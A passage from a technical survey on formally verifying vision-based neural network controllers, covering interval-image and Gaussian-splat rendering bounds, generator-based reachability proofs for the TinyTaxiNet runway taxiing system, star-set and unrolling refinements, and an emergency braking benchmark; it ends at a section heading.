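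The regions also help find rare failures. In seven cases, searching them revealed collisions that 30 minutes of random simulation had missed. Where collisions were common, simulation found more than the search did, with 23 against 8 in one scene and 15 against 3 in another.

### Interval images

Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, switch to interval images, which store the lowest and highest red, green and blue values of each pixel. The program first considers each triangle separately, which produces few different images because a triangle has only three corners. For every pixel, it records the triangle's ranges of color and distance. It then combines the triangles, leaving one out of a pixel only if another is certain to be nearer.

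In their example, a red triangle stands in front of a green one. A pixel that the red triangle covers from every camera position is red. Near the edges of both triangles, a pixel could be red, green or the white of the background. The smallest ranges that contain these three colors run from 0 to 255 in every channel, so they allow all 16.8 million colors. The printed procedure takes a triangle's color from one corner, which is correct only for single-colored triangles.

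For each command, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN checks whether any image within the ranges could produce it, and the program follows every command that remains possible. If a path hits an obstacle, the program traces the colliding positions back to the last point where the path branched, divides them into smaller boxes and repeats the analysis there. The program analyzes any boxes that stay undecided with the older method of image-invariant regions, so the final result is still exact in principle.

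The table gives some of Habeeb and colleagues' results for the new tool, CamVerif, and the older one, AirVerif. A command counts as ruled out if the verifier showed that no image within the ranges produces it.

| Scene | Edges | Distance | AirVerif | CamVerif | Commands ruled out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min | 24 of 36 | Safe |
| Road 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3 h | 124 of 252 | Safe |
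| Road 17 | 171 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 2 min | 6 of 9 | Counterexample |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | No result | 48 min | 23 of 36 | Safe |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | No result | 36 h | 81 of 654 | Safe |
| London streets | 68,400 | 10.5 m | No result | 82 h | 0 of 1,209 | Safe |
| Trees | 9,987 | 25.5 m | No result | Stopped at 20 h | 15 of 594 | Inconclusive |

The warehouse robot follows a yellow line and has its own small network. Altogether, CamVerif proved 21 cases safe and found counterexamples in 7, while AirVerif finished 15 of these 28. The difference is greatest in detailed scenes. In the Buildings scene, AirVerif needed more than nine hours to find 22 regions within the starting cube, whereas CamVerif computed the cube's interval image in three minutes. Five further cases, all over a longer distance of 25.5 m, had no verdict after 20 hours. Habeeb and colleagues expect the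 tool to prove them all safe given enough time, but an undecided case may also contain a collision.

The London result depends much less on the camera than it seems to. The verifier never ruled out a command, so every sequence of left, straight and right avoids the obstacles over those 10.5 m, and a controller choosing commands at random would have passed the same check.

In six of the road scenes, by contrast, only one command was possible at each of 12 steps. These proofs do depend on the camera and the network, but each covers a single path. The equations of motion shift the starting cube without enlarging it, so the drone stays within a corridor about a centimeter wide. The 12 steps cover 10.5 m, which puts the images almost 0.9 m apart. The real drone that the model is based on takes an image about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 26 m/s to match that spacing.

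### Pixels that change together

Interval images don't record how pixels vary together, which is how the post in the first example could vanish. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) preserves some of this information by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the movement. It treats the picture as a stack of flat cutouts, one for each moving object. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link's cutout rotates with its joint. The second link's cutout rotates with its own joint and shifts to follow the end of the first link.

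Each cutout has a mask $\alpha$, which describes how much of a pixel the object covers, from 0 to 1. For one object in front of a background, the blended pixel is

$$\text{pixel} = \alpha \cdot \text{object} + (1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{background},$$

and with several objects the rule applies repeatedly from back to front.

Suppose a black pole turns from 40° to 45° in front of a white background. The pole's mask rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 at one pixel and falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at a neighboring pixel. The first pixel darkens from 204 to 102 while the second brightens from 51 to 153. Tracking a separate range for each pixel would allow both to be dark at once. Expressing both values as linear functions of the angle keeps their sum at 255.

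Real pixel values rarely change this steadily, so a tool called DeepG computes two linear functions for each pixel of each cutout, one that never exceeds the true value and one that never falls below it. A method called CROWN then carries these bounds through the blending and the network to get a range of commands. Combining the commands with the current states gives a box that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

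Estornell and colleagues applied the method to Acrobot, a single pendulum and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers were six-layer fully connected networks, trained by reinforcement learning on color images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The boxes remained useful for several steps but widened over time, most for Acrobot's second link. Larger images tended to give looser boxes, but each image size had its own trained controller, so the controllers' behavior may also explain the difference.

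Bounding the largest images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot, not counting the time for the network and the equations of motion. These experiments close the control loop, but they compare the boxes with sampled runs and do not define an unsafe region or prove that a controller avoids one. The method also requires a scene that separates into objects with known movements in the image, so it suits simulators better than real street scenes.

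### Scenes made of Gaussian splats

A Gaussian splat is a soft-edged colored blob, and a scene can contain hundreds of thousands of them. Software fits the blobs to photographs, so nobody has to build a model of a real place from triangles. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute bounds on all the images a camera could record of such a scene from a range of positions and directions.

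The renderer expresses each blob's position and shape relative to the camera, then projects both onto the image. Linear bounds work well for these two steps. Next it calculates the blob's opacity at each pixel, which requires inverting the matrix that describes the blob's shape. For a long, thin blob, this matrix is close to having no inverse, so inverting it magnifies small uncertainties. In one case, an entry known to within about 1% produced an entry in the inverse that ranged from 38 to 52.

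Li and colleagues reduce the problem by writing the matrix inverse as a series around a central matrix and bounding the remainder. The series needs mostly additions and multiplications. Refitting the scene with a penalty on thin blobs also made the bounds much tighter.

The last step sorts the blobs by distance and blends them. If $c_i$ is a blob's color and $a_i$ its opacity at the pixel, the result is

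$$\text{pixel} = \sum_i c_i\, a_i \prod_{j \text{ in front of } i} (1 - a_j).$$

If a white blob with color 1 and a black blob with color 0 both have an opacity of 0.8, the pixel is 0.8 with the white blob in front and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the black one in front. If the camera's movement can change their order, a bound based on sorting allows either blob in each place in the sorted list. The upper bound then counts the white blob twice, giving 0.8 + 0.16 = 0.96, and the lower bound counts the black blob twice, giving 0.

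Comparing every pair of blobs instead of sorting them solves the problem. Each blob then appears once in the sum, and the only uncertainty is how much of it the others hide. In the example, the white blob contributes between 0.16 and 0.8 and the black one contributes nothing, so the bounds are exact.

With plain interval arithmetic, the pairwise form is not always tighter. If the second blob is gray with color 0.5, the pixel is either 0.88 or 0.56. Adding the separate ranges gives 0.24 to 1.2, because they include the impossible case in which each blob is in front of the other. Li and colleagues use linear bounds instead, and in their test with three blobs the upper bound on red fell from 0.653 with sorting to 0.575 with pairs. The highest value in random samples was 0.574.

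Full scenes are harder. The tests used scenes with about 57,000 to 878,000 blobs and measured the average distance between a pixel's upper and lower colors. This gap is 0 when the color is known exactly and 1.73 when nothing is known about it. For a toy bulldozer rendered at 80 by 80 pixels, camera displacements of up to 10 cm gave an average gap of 0.85 after 45 minutes of computation, compared with 0.31 in random samples. For a garden, the gap was 1.10, compared with 0.08 in samples. Sampling can miss extreme values, but differences this large suggest that most of the gap comes from the method.

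On scenes converted from the triangle models of Habeeb and colleagues, the splat method was up to about 14 times faster than interval images and could also handle a rotating camera. Its average gap was similar to that of interval images for the smallest camera movements and larger for the others. In a pine tree scene, for example, doubling the movement from 1 to 2 cm raised the splat method's gap from 0.07 to 0.24, while the gap for interval images stayed at 0.05.

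In their experiments, Li and colleagues compute only pixel bounds and include no controller. They leave closed-loop verification to future work. A proof would also depend on how well the scene model reproduces the real place, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) lists the soundness of such models as an open question.

Later work addresses parts of the problem. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) study whether a network still recognizes a flat traffic sign when the camera's pose is uncertain. Their study concerns the network's output, not a vehicle's path. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) closes the loop, but with a learned image model in place of the renderer.

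## Runway taxiing verified with a trained image generator

The renderers in the previous section calculate every pixel from a model of the scene. A trained generator needs no scene model because it learns from example frames what the camera records at each state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer, introduced the method, and Katz, Corso and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in 2022. Since then, Cai and colleagues have computed tighter reachable sets for the same system, and Akinwande and colleagues have trained smaller generators that reproduce the images more faithfully. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* has added statistical bounds that hold for any distribution of images.

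The 2021 study verifies TinyTaxiNet, the small taxiing network that takes 128 gray pixels as input. Researchers could already follow sets of states through a closed loop when the network had only a few numbers as input, as aircraft collision avoidance networks do. Katz (2023) explains in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* that this was possible because the network had few inputs and the set of plausible inputs was well defined. Images lack both properties, but placing a generator in front of TinyTaxiNet restores them, because the generator's only inputs are the two state variables and two latent variables, all with fixed ranges.

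### Learning images from 10,000 frames

The generator comes from a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposing training goals. The generator $G$ takes a state $s$ and latent variables $z$ and produces an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and a state, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the image is to be a real frame from that state. In the standard form, training solves

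$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(o, s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(s,z),\, s)\big)\big],$$

where $o$ is a real frame taken at state $s$. Suppose the discriminator gives a real frame 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. With natural logarithms, the expression is then −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, the expression falls to −1.02. Training the discriminator pushes the value up again. The discriminator also receives the state, so a sharp picture with the centerline in the wrong place should still score badly.

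The real frames in this study were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one stretch of runway. The two latent variables have to account for the differences between frames taken at the same state. Training does not tie either variable to a particular cause, so, as Akinwande and colleagues point out, a range of values for them does not correspond to a clear range of physical conditions.

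The proof later divides the state space into 16,384 cells, so at least 6,384 of them contain none of the 10,000 training frames. In those cells, the generator produces both the typical image and the variation around it from what it learned at other states.

### Replacing the large generator with a small one

The first generator was a deep convolutional network. Akinwande and colleagues count 2.76 million parameters in it, which would make verification very slow. Katz and her coauthors tried training a small fully connected generator the same way, with a discriminator, but it collapsed, losing most of the variation between images.

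Mode collapse is common in adversarial training. The discriminator scores each image separately, so a generator can score well by producing one convincing image per state, whatever the values of the latent variables. For verification, this is worse than blurry images. Less variation in the images narrows the range of possible steering commands, which makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers hardly any of the images that the camera could record.

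The solution was distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one. The large generator supplies an image for each choice of state and latent variables, and the small network learns to reproduce that image from the same inputs. This is supervised learning, so it needs no discriminator, and the small network's error increases if it ignores the latent variables.

The copy has about 232,000 parameters, one twelfth as many as the original. Akinwande and colleagues later compared images from both generators with held-out simulator frames. The large generator had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.0414 and the small one 0.0407. On a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.855 and 0.849. By these average measures, the small generator matched the simulator about as well as the large one. The proof uses only the small generator, so it covers only the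 images that generator can produce.

### Removing the pixels

The small generator's output is TinyTaxiNet's input, so the two can run as one network. A generator with four inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and 128 outputs has 231,552 parameters, which matches the published count. TinyTaxiNet adds three hidden layers with 32 ReLUs in total, so the joined network has 1,056 ReLUs. The exact geometric camera in *NNLander-VeriF* needed 34,816 ReLUs for images with twice as many pixels.

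No ReLU separates the generator's last layer from TinyTaxiNet's first. Both layers only multiply and add, so a single layer can do the work of the two, and the 128 pixels disappear even as an intermediate result. Cai and colleagues list eight layers for the joined network, one fewer than the two networks have separately. The steering law is linear too, and Julian and colleagues had already shown how to merge such a law into the network's last layer. The result is a function

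$$\phi = N(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)$$

from four numbers to a steering angle. A verifier can bound it over a box of inputs without knowing that it ever involved images.

### Following one cell for one second

The proof divides the state space into 128 by 128 cells. In the version Cai and colleagues describe, the grid covers 11 m on either side of the centerline and headings up to 30° in either direction, so each cell spans 22/128 = 0.172 m across the runway and 60/128 = 0.469° of heading.

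In one cell, the aircraft is between 4.98 and 5.16 m from the centerline and points between 0 and 0.47° away from it. If the network estimated the state exactly, the steering angle would lie between −4.02° and −3.69°. For illustration, suppose the estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5 m and 0.5°, depending on the latent variables. The steering angle can then shift by up to 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.59° in either direction, giving a range of −4.61° to −3.10°.

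The verifier must find such a range without being given the size of the errors. It uses branch and bound, a search that repeatedly splits the box of inputs. To find the lowest steering angle, it first computes a quick but loose bound for the whole box, which might show that the angle is never below −6°. It also evaluates the network at some points and might find an angle of −4.55° at one of them. The true minimum lies between those two numbers. The verifier then splits the box, bounds each part separately, and continues with the part that has the lowest bound. When the remaining gap is small enough, it keeps the lower number, which is safe to use even if no input produces an angle that low. A second search finds the highest angle.

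Each search covers the cell's small range of states but the full range of both latent variables, so the steering range includes the command for every image the generator can produce for any state in the cell.

The next step uses the fact that the equations of motion are monotone: over one second, increasing the starting offset, the starting heading or the steering angle never decreases the final offset or heading. This holds at the moderate angles involved here. The lowest final values therefore come from combining the three lowest inputs, and the highest from combining the three highest. With twenty updates of 0.05 s, the changes are approximately

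$$p' = p + 5\,\theta + 2.375 \tan\phi, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \tan\phi,$$

with $\theta$ in radians. The factor 2.375 is less than half of 5 because each update moves the aircraft before turning it. For the example cell, the lower limit on the offset is 4.98 − 2.375 × 0.0807 = 4.79 m. The remaining limits follow in the same way:

| | Start | After 1 s, exact estimates | After 1 s, errors up to 0.5 m and 0.5° |
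|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error | 4.98 to 5.16 m | 4.82 to 5.04 m | 4.79 to 5.07 m |
| Heading error | 0 to 0.47° | −4.03 to −3.22° | −4.62 to −2.63° |
| Cells touched | 1 | 6 | 15 |

The algorithm counts a cell as a successor if the resulting rectangle touches any part of it, even just a corner. With the actual networks, the same procedure gives 18 successors for the cell that Cai and colleagues show.

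Even with exact estimates, the rectangle is larger than the true reachable set. Its highest heading combines the cell's most outward heading with its weakest correction, although the controller corrects more strongly when the aircraft points farther outward. Rounding up to whole cells adds more states. Both errors are conservative, and accepting them lets the algorithm use only one list of successors per cell. Once it has all 16,384 lists, it can check both properties of the aircraft from the lists alone, without the networks or the equations of motion.

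### Staying on the runway

The first property is that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centerline. The algorithm marks the cells beyond the edges and works backwards from them, as Sun and colleagues did from the obstacles in their floor plans. If $S(c)$ is the set of successors of cell $c$, and $M$ is 1 for marked cells and 0 for the others, each pass computes

$$M_{k+1}(c) = \max\Big(M_k(c),\; \max_{c' \in S(c)} M_k(c')\Big).$$

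This is dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the answers to shorter ones. After $k$ passes, the marked cells are those that might lead off the runway within $k$ seconds. Eventually a pass adds no new marks, because the grid is finite and no pass removes a mark. After that, an aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never reach a marked one, so the result holds for any length of time.

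*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* reports that the aircraft is safe from any position on the runway as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The remaining cells of starting positions and headings are near the runway's edges, with the aircraft pointing outward. Katz labels them "potentially unsafe" because the over-approximation reaches the edge from these cells, though the aircraft itself might not.

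Some of those starts fail however good the network is. For example, an aircraft that starts 9.9 m from the centerline and points 10° outward crosses the edge even with exact estimates. The controller steers at −11.7°, but the aircraft moves another 0.39 m outward before the turn takes effect. From 9.5 m with the same heading, it gets no farther than 9.90 m and then turns back. A marked cell around the second start would therefore reflect errors in the estimates or looseness in the method. The map of marked cells does not separate these causes from unavoidable failures. Separating them would take simulations from inside the cells.

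The proof covers far more starting states than the renderer-based proofs of the previous section, most of which began with a cube 1 cm wide. This is possible because the state has only two variables, so a grid can cover all of it, and because the joined network is small enough to analyze thousands of times. With a third state variable divided just as finely, the grid would have about two million cells.

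### Moving toward the center

An aircraft could stay on the runway forever while weaving from one edge to the other. The second property therefore concerns where it ends up. The algorithm starts with all cells that contain a state within 10 m of the centerline and 10° of its direction, and replaces them with the union of their successors:

$$C_{k+1} = \bigcup_{c \in C_k} S(c).$$

On the grid described above, the starting set has 118 columns and 44 rows, or 5,192 cells. Some aircraft start at the edge and leave the runway immediately, but the grid extends 1 m beyond each edge, so the calculation can follow them off the runway and back. The model does not include the terrain beside the runway, and its aircraft steers the same way there as on the runway.

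The study found that the set shrinks toward the centerline and stops changing after 16 seconds, which makes it invariant. When Cai and colleagues reran the method, the set also stopped changing, but after 22 seconds. The cause of the difference is unclear because the 2021 paper does not state the time step of its equations of motion.

In the rerun, the final set has 661 cells, about 4% of the grid and the same area as a rectangle measuring 5.3 m by 10°. "Near the center" therefore allows considerable movement around the line. The set cannot shrink to a single point, because the latent variables can change freely every second and each step rounds up to whole cells.

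### Measuring which real images the generator covers

Both results cover only the simulator frames that the generator can reproduce, and they may cover even fewer frames from a real camera.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the camera records an image that the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover the controller's response to it, and this gap does not show up in the calculation. The generator may also produce images that no camera would record. These add unnecessary cases, which make the proof harder and may make it fail, but they do not weaken a proof that succeeds.

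The study therefore measures recall, the share of real images that the generator can reproduce. Exact reproduction of all 128 pixels is too much to expect, so the measure finds the distance from each training image $o_i$ to the nearest image in the set $\mathcal{G}$ that the generator can produce:

$$\text{recall}(\epsilon) = \text{share of training images with } \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \|o_i - g\| \le \epsilon.$$

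Katz plots recall against the distance tolerance to compare two versions of the generator. If four images had distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.8, recall would be 75% at a tolerance of 0.5 and would reach 100% only at 1.8. The curve shows more than an average error does, because a few images far from anything the generator produces delay its rise to 100% but might barely change the average. A collapsed generator would also do badly, since its images would be close to only a few of the frames from each part of the state space.

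High recall on single frames is very useful because the proof lets the latent variables change at every step. If the generator could reproduce each frame of a taxiing run exactly, at the state where the camera recorded it, the proof would cover the whole run, even if the generator had never produced those frames in that order.

Recall has two limitations. First, a training image at distance 0.5 from the nearest generated image is close to the set that the proof covers but still outside it. The network might respond differently to the two images, as it does in attacks that change an image only slightly. To include the training image, the verifier would have to allow every change of up to 0.5 around each generated image, which would widen the steering ranges. Second, recall is measured on the training frames, so it can show that the generator has lost something in those 10,000 frames but can't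 detect anything the frames never contained.

### The reduced latent range

The latent variables originally ranged from −1 to 1. Near the ends of this range, the generated images contained artifacts, visible features that the simulator's frames do not have. Katz and her coauthors gave this as their reason for limiting both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 in the proof.

The smaller latent range makes the proof easier to complete but weakens its conclusion. It removes 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the area of the latent square, so the guarantee is still valid but covers only images generated from the rest. If every excluded image has artifacts, the、guarantee loses only cases that a real flight would never produce. But if some ordinary frames can be reproduced only with a latent value of 0.9, they are excluded too, and the controller may respond badly to them even though the proof succeeds.

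Excluding images that contain artifacts is justified, but the excluded region may also contain images without them. Recall can test this if the search for the nearest image uses the same reduced range as the proof. If recall stays the same after the cut, the generator can reproduce the training frames just as well without the excluded region. Any drop in recall shows how many frames are now farther from the set that the proof covers.

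Nobody can describe the excluded region in physical terms, because the latent variables have no assigned meaning. If one of them represented the aircraft's distance along the runway, the excluded region would correspond to particular sections of pavement, which an operator could avoid or test separately. With this generator, an operator cannot tell from the day's conditions whether the camera's images fall within the range that the proof covers.

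## Reducing the error that builds up over control steps

A proof can fail even when the modeled aircraft never leaves the runway, because each step of the calculation adds states that cannot occur. Cai and colleagues traced these extra states to one-step error and multi-step error, and changed the grid method from the previous section to reduce both. They call the original method the baseline.

### Two sources of excess

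One-step error arises within a single control period because the baseline treats every steering angle in a cell's range as possible at every state in that cell.

Multi-step error arises between control periods because the baseline enlarges each result to fill whole cells and then starts the next step from every state in those cells.

A vehicle that moves in one dimension is enough to show both. It starts between 5 and 6 m from a line, and at each step the controller moves it closer to the line by 30% of its current distance. The cells are 1 m wide, and the vehicle must be within 3 m of the line after two steps. It always meets this requirement, since a start at 5 m leads to 3.5 m and then 2.45 m, and a start at 6 m leads to 4.2 m and then 2.94 m.

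For the starting cell, the baseline computes a movement of 1.5 to 1.8 m. It subtracts the largest movement from the smallest distance (5 − 1.8 = 3.2 m) and the smallest movement from the largest distance (6 − 1.5 = 4.5 m). The resulting range overlaps two cells, 3 to 4 m and 4 to 5 m. The same calculation gives 1.8 to 3.1 m for the nearer cell and 2.5 to 3.8 m for the farther one. The proof fails because 3.8 m is beyond the limit.

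| Calculation | After step 1 | Start of step 2 | After step 2 | Cells touched | Within 3 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.2–4.5 m | 3–5 m | 1.8–3.8 m | 3 | Inconclusive |
| Movement tied to distance, whole cells at each step | 3.5–4.2 m | 3–5 m | 2.1–3.5 m | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Separate ranges, no rounding after step 1 | 3.2–4.5 m | 3.2–4.5 m | 1.85–3.54 m | 3 | Inconclusive |
| Movement tied to distance, no rounding after step 1 | 3.5–4.2 m | 3.5–4.2 m | 2.45–2.94 m | 1 | Proved |

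In this example, removing only one kind of error still leaves the upper limit at about 3.5 m. The proof needs both corrections.

### Composition

Composition treats the image generator, the perception network, the steering law and the equations of motion as a single function from the current state to the next one, so the verifier bounds the next state directly. For the vehicle above, it would bound $x - 0.3x = 0.7x$ instead of first bounding $0.3x$ and then subtracting it.

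The simplest way to reduce this error is to append the equations of motion to the networks as one more layer. This suits linear equations, which have the same form as an ordinary network layer. The taxiing equations contain a sine and a tangent. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN supports both functions but failed on this system.

The tangent of the steering angle caused the failure. Alpha-beta-CROWN propagates bounds through the layers, starting with loose ranges for the intermediate values and tightening them later. The tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°, so its range is finite only if the angle's range stays strictly between −90° and 90°. With exact estimates, the steering law never returns more than about 21° on the grid. But the tool's first range for the steering angle was so wide that the tangent's range became infinite, which left no usable bound on the next heading.

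### Star sets

Cai and colleagues therefore used a second form of composition, which keeps track of the exact relationship between the state and the steering angle. It represents regions as star sets. A star set consists of a center $c$, a few directions $v_i$, and linear limits on how far a point may lie from the center along each direction:

$$\{\,c + a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_n v_n \;:\; a_1, \dots, a_n \text{ satisfy the linear limits}\,\}.$$

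The vehicle's starting distances form the star set $5.5 + 0.5a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1. Its movement is $-1.65 - 0.15a$, with the same $a$. Adding the two gives $3.85 + 0.35a$, which runs from 3.5 to 4.2 m, the true range. The baseline's intervals are wider because they do not record that the same value of $a$ determines both the starting distance and the movement.

A linear layer only moves the star set's center and changes its directions. A ReLU bends the region if its input can be positive or negative, so the tool nnenum splits the star set where the input is zero and adds a linear constraint to each half. The ReLU is then linear on both halves. After the last layer, the resulting star sets together contain exactly the possible steering angles, each still tied to the states and latent variables that produce it. This analysis is practical only when every activation function is a ReLU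 and the network is of moderate size, because the number of star sets can grow very quickly with the number of ReLUs. The joined taxiing network meets both conditions.

The equations of motion would bend the star sets again. To prevent this, the method replaces each curve with a straight line through its value at the center of the star set and adds an interval that covers the largest possible error. For the tangent, with center $\phi^*$, this gives

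$$\tan\phi \in \tan\phi^* + (1 + \tan^2\phi^*)(\phi - \phi^*) + E,$$

where $E$ is the error interval. The added excess is tiny. If a star set contains steering angles within 0.5° of −3.7°, the approximation changes the heading after one second by at most about 0.0003°, while a cell is 0.47° high. The tangent also stays finite here, because the exact analysis has already established which steering angles can occur.

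The paper gives the derivative of $\tan\phi$ as $\tan^2\phi$ instead of $1 + \tan^2\phi$. At −3.7° that would be 0.004 instead of 1.004, so differences in steering would hardly affect the heading and the computed sets would be much too small. The error formula below it uses the correct derivative, which suggests a misprint.

### Unrolling

Composition does not reduce the multi-step error, because the method still expands every result to whole cells before the next step. Unrolling expands results less often. It feeds the output of one complete control step into a second copy of the same step, and the verifier analyzes both copies as one large network. When $m$ steps are unrolled, the verifier goes from the starting cells to the states $m$ steps later and expands the result to whole cells only at the end.

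Jumping ahead $m$ steps at a time would leave the steps in between unchecked. With $m = 2$ and one control step per second, the calculation would give the aircraft's possible states only after 2, 4 and 6 seconds. An aircraft 9.9 m from the centerline after 2 seconds could be at 10.1 m after 3 seconds and back at 9.8 m after 4, and the violation would go undetected. The algorithm therefore computes the sets for all steps from 1 to $m$ and checks each against the unsafe region. Only the set for step $m$ becomes the start of the next round, so the excess in the intermediate sets does not carry forward.

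The backward version, which looks for all cells that might lead to a violation, also needs the shorter steps. It first marks the unsafe cells and every cell that could reach them in 1 to $m-1$ steps, then works backwards in jumps of $m$ steps. With $m = 3$, for example, it finds a violation seven steps ahead by combining a single step with two jumps of three steps.

Each added step makes the calculation harder because it adds another copy of the loop, with 1,056 more ReLUs. It also adds two more latent variables, since the surroundings can change between images. Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for the taxiing aircraft.

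### Results for the taxiing aircraft

The comparison uses the same system and grid as the original proof. The one-step and two-step methods both use star sets, and the two-step method adds unrolling.

| | Baseline | One-step method | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set, from a start within 10 m and 10° | 661 | 383 | 240 |
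| Time until the set stops changing | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |
| Computing time for all cells | Not reported | 51 h | 3,955 h |

For the single starting cell, the baseline gives 18 reachable cells after one second, compared with 13 for the one-step method. At convergence, the two-step method's set has 64% fewer cells than the baseline's, though it takes four seconds longer to converge.

Composition accounts for most of the improvement at convergence, removing 278 cells, and unrolling removes another 143. Unrolling also raises the average computing time per cell from about 11 seconds to more than 14 minutes. The ratio of 77 between the total times is only a rough guide, because the totals combine times from several machines with different hardware. On a single machine, the two-step analysis of the whole grid would take more than five months.

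A third published convergence time for the baseline is 20 seconds, compared with 16 in the original study and 22 in the rerun. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, reproduce a plot from the 2022 journal version with this time. Their own variant of the method also took 20 seconds. They attribute small differences between their sets and the published ones to how the equations of motion are treated and how the network's output is bounded.

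### Where the baseline proof fails

Cai and colleagues tested two cases that leave less room for excess than the original settings, which makes a tighter set matter more.

In one experiment, the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, at 0.34 m by 0.94°. This leaves a quarter as many cells to analyze, but expanding a set to whole cells then adds more states. The aircraft started within 9 m of the centerline and 10° of its direction. After 3 seconds, the sets from the baseline and from the one-step method, which uses star sets alone, both extended beyond the runway edge at 10 m. Only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway.

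The other case used the same aircraft but a controller with less training, which returns to the centerline more slowly. A fast controller offsets some of the excess by pulling the reachable set inward at every step, but a slow one gives the excess more time to accumulate. The aircraft started up to 9.9 m to one side of the centerline, either parallel to it or, from the far positions, pointing up to 10° toward it. The baseline's reachable set crossed the runway edge after 15 seconds, while the one-step and two-step methods both proved the aircraft safe.

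The baseline is inconclusive in both cases, and the successful proofs show that the violations in its sets were not real. Two chosen examples cannot show how often the new method would succeed where the baseline fails, but they do show that a proof can fail because of the grid rather than the controller.

### More frequent control

The baseline method expands the set to whole cells after every control step, so more frequent control makes the proof harder, even though control engineers usually expect it to improve performance.

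An aircraft pointing 5° away from the centerline moves 0.44 m sideways in one second, or about two and a half cells. If the controller acts 100 times a second, the aircraft moves only 4 mm between actions, but that can be enough to cross into the next cell. The method then marks that whole cell as reachable, including its far side, from which another 4 mm leads into the following cell. The computed set can therefore advance one cell per step and cross the 58 cells between the centerline and the runway edge in about 0.6 seconds. At 5°, the aircraft itself would need 23 seconds, even with no steering.

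ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues measured the effect on the taxiing aircraft by changing only how often the controller acts. The table gives the share of cells from which they calculate that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Control actions per second | Cells that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The last row comes from a new method for a controller that adjusts the steering continuously. Around each cell, the method approximates the generator, network and steering law with one linear function of the state, plus a margin for the difference between that function and the network's output. Substituting the linear function into the equations of motion keeps the steering tied to the state, as composition does. A standard reachability tool then propagates the set through a longer time step and expands it to whole cells only at the end, so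 how often the set expands no longer depends on how often the controller acts.

To choose the region in which the linear function must hold, the method runs random simulations from the cell, encloses their start and end points, and adds some extra space. It enlarges the region if the computed set leaves it during the time step. A proof also requires that the network's output stay within the margin throughout the region, which a verifier has to check separately. This check is the weak point, because for about 80% of the cells alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute that the output stays within the margin, even with alpha-beta-CROWN's time limit raised to 12 hours.

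The tools confirmed the margin for most of the remaining cells but found counterexamples in a few, where the output exceeded the margin by about 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all the margins by 10%, which reduced the share of cells that pass from 84% to 83%. The small drop suggests that the result does not depend on the exact margin. Some checks are still missing, however, so the 83% is proven only if the margins hold. The figures for the fixed control rates depend on the same kind of margin, whereas the star-set analysis computes the steering angles exactly.

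## Emergency braking and the limits of computation

The taxiing proofs involve images of 128 gray pixels. Cai and colleagues also built a benchmark with larger images and networks, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. Other researchers have since worked on the same benchmark, so its results show how the computation needed for such proofs has changed.

### The braking car

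The state consists of the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead, up to 60 m, and the car's speed $v$, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, a perception network reads an image of 32 by 32 pixels and estimates the distance. A second network takes this estimate and the true speed, and returns a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. The car then moves according to

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

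Akinwande and colleagues took these constants from the released model. Cai and colleagues print the deceleration as $0.0042 + 0.009u$. If that were in m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s would take more than twelve minutes to stop under full braking. The two versions agree if the printed numbers are the speed lost per step as a fraction of 30 m/s.

Even with no braking command, the modeled car loses 2.53 m/s every second. From 10 m/s it stops in about 20 m without braking and in 6.6 m with full braking.

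The grid has 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables as input. Its published description gives the latent variables a standard normal distribution, but the proof holds only for values between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability that a random draw puts all four in that range is about four in a billion. Unless the generator is extremely sensitive to these variables, the proof covers little more than one image for each distance.

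### Why slower control is easier to verify

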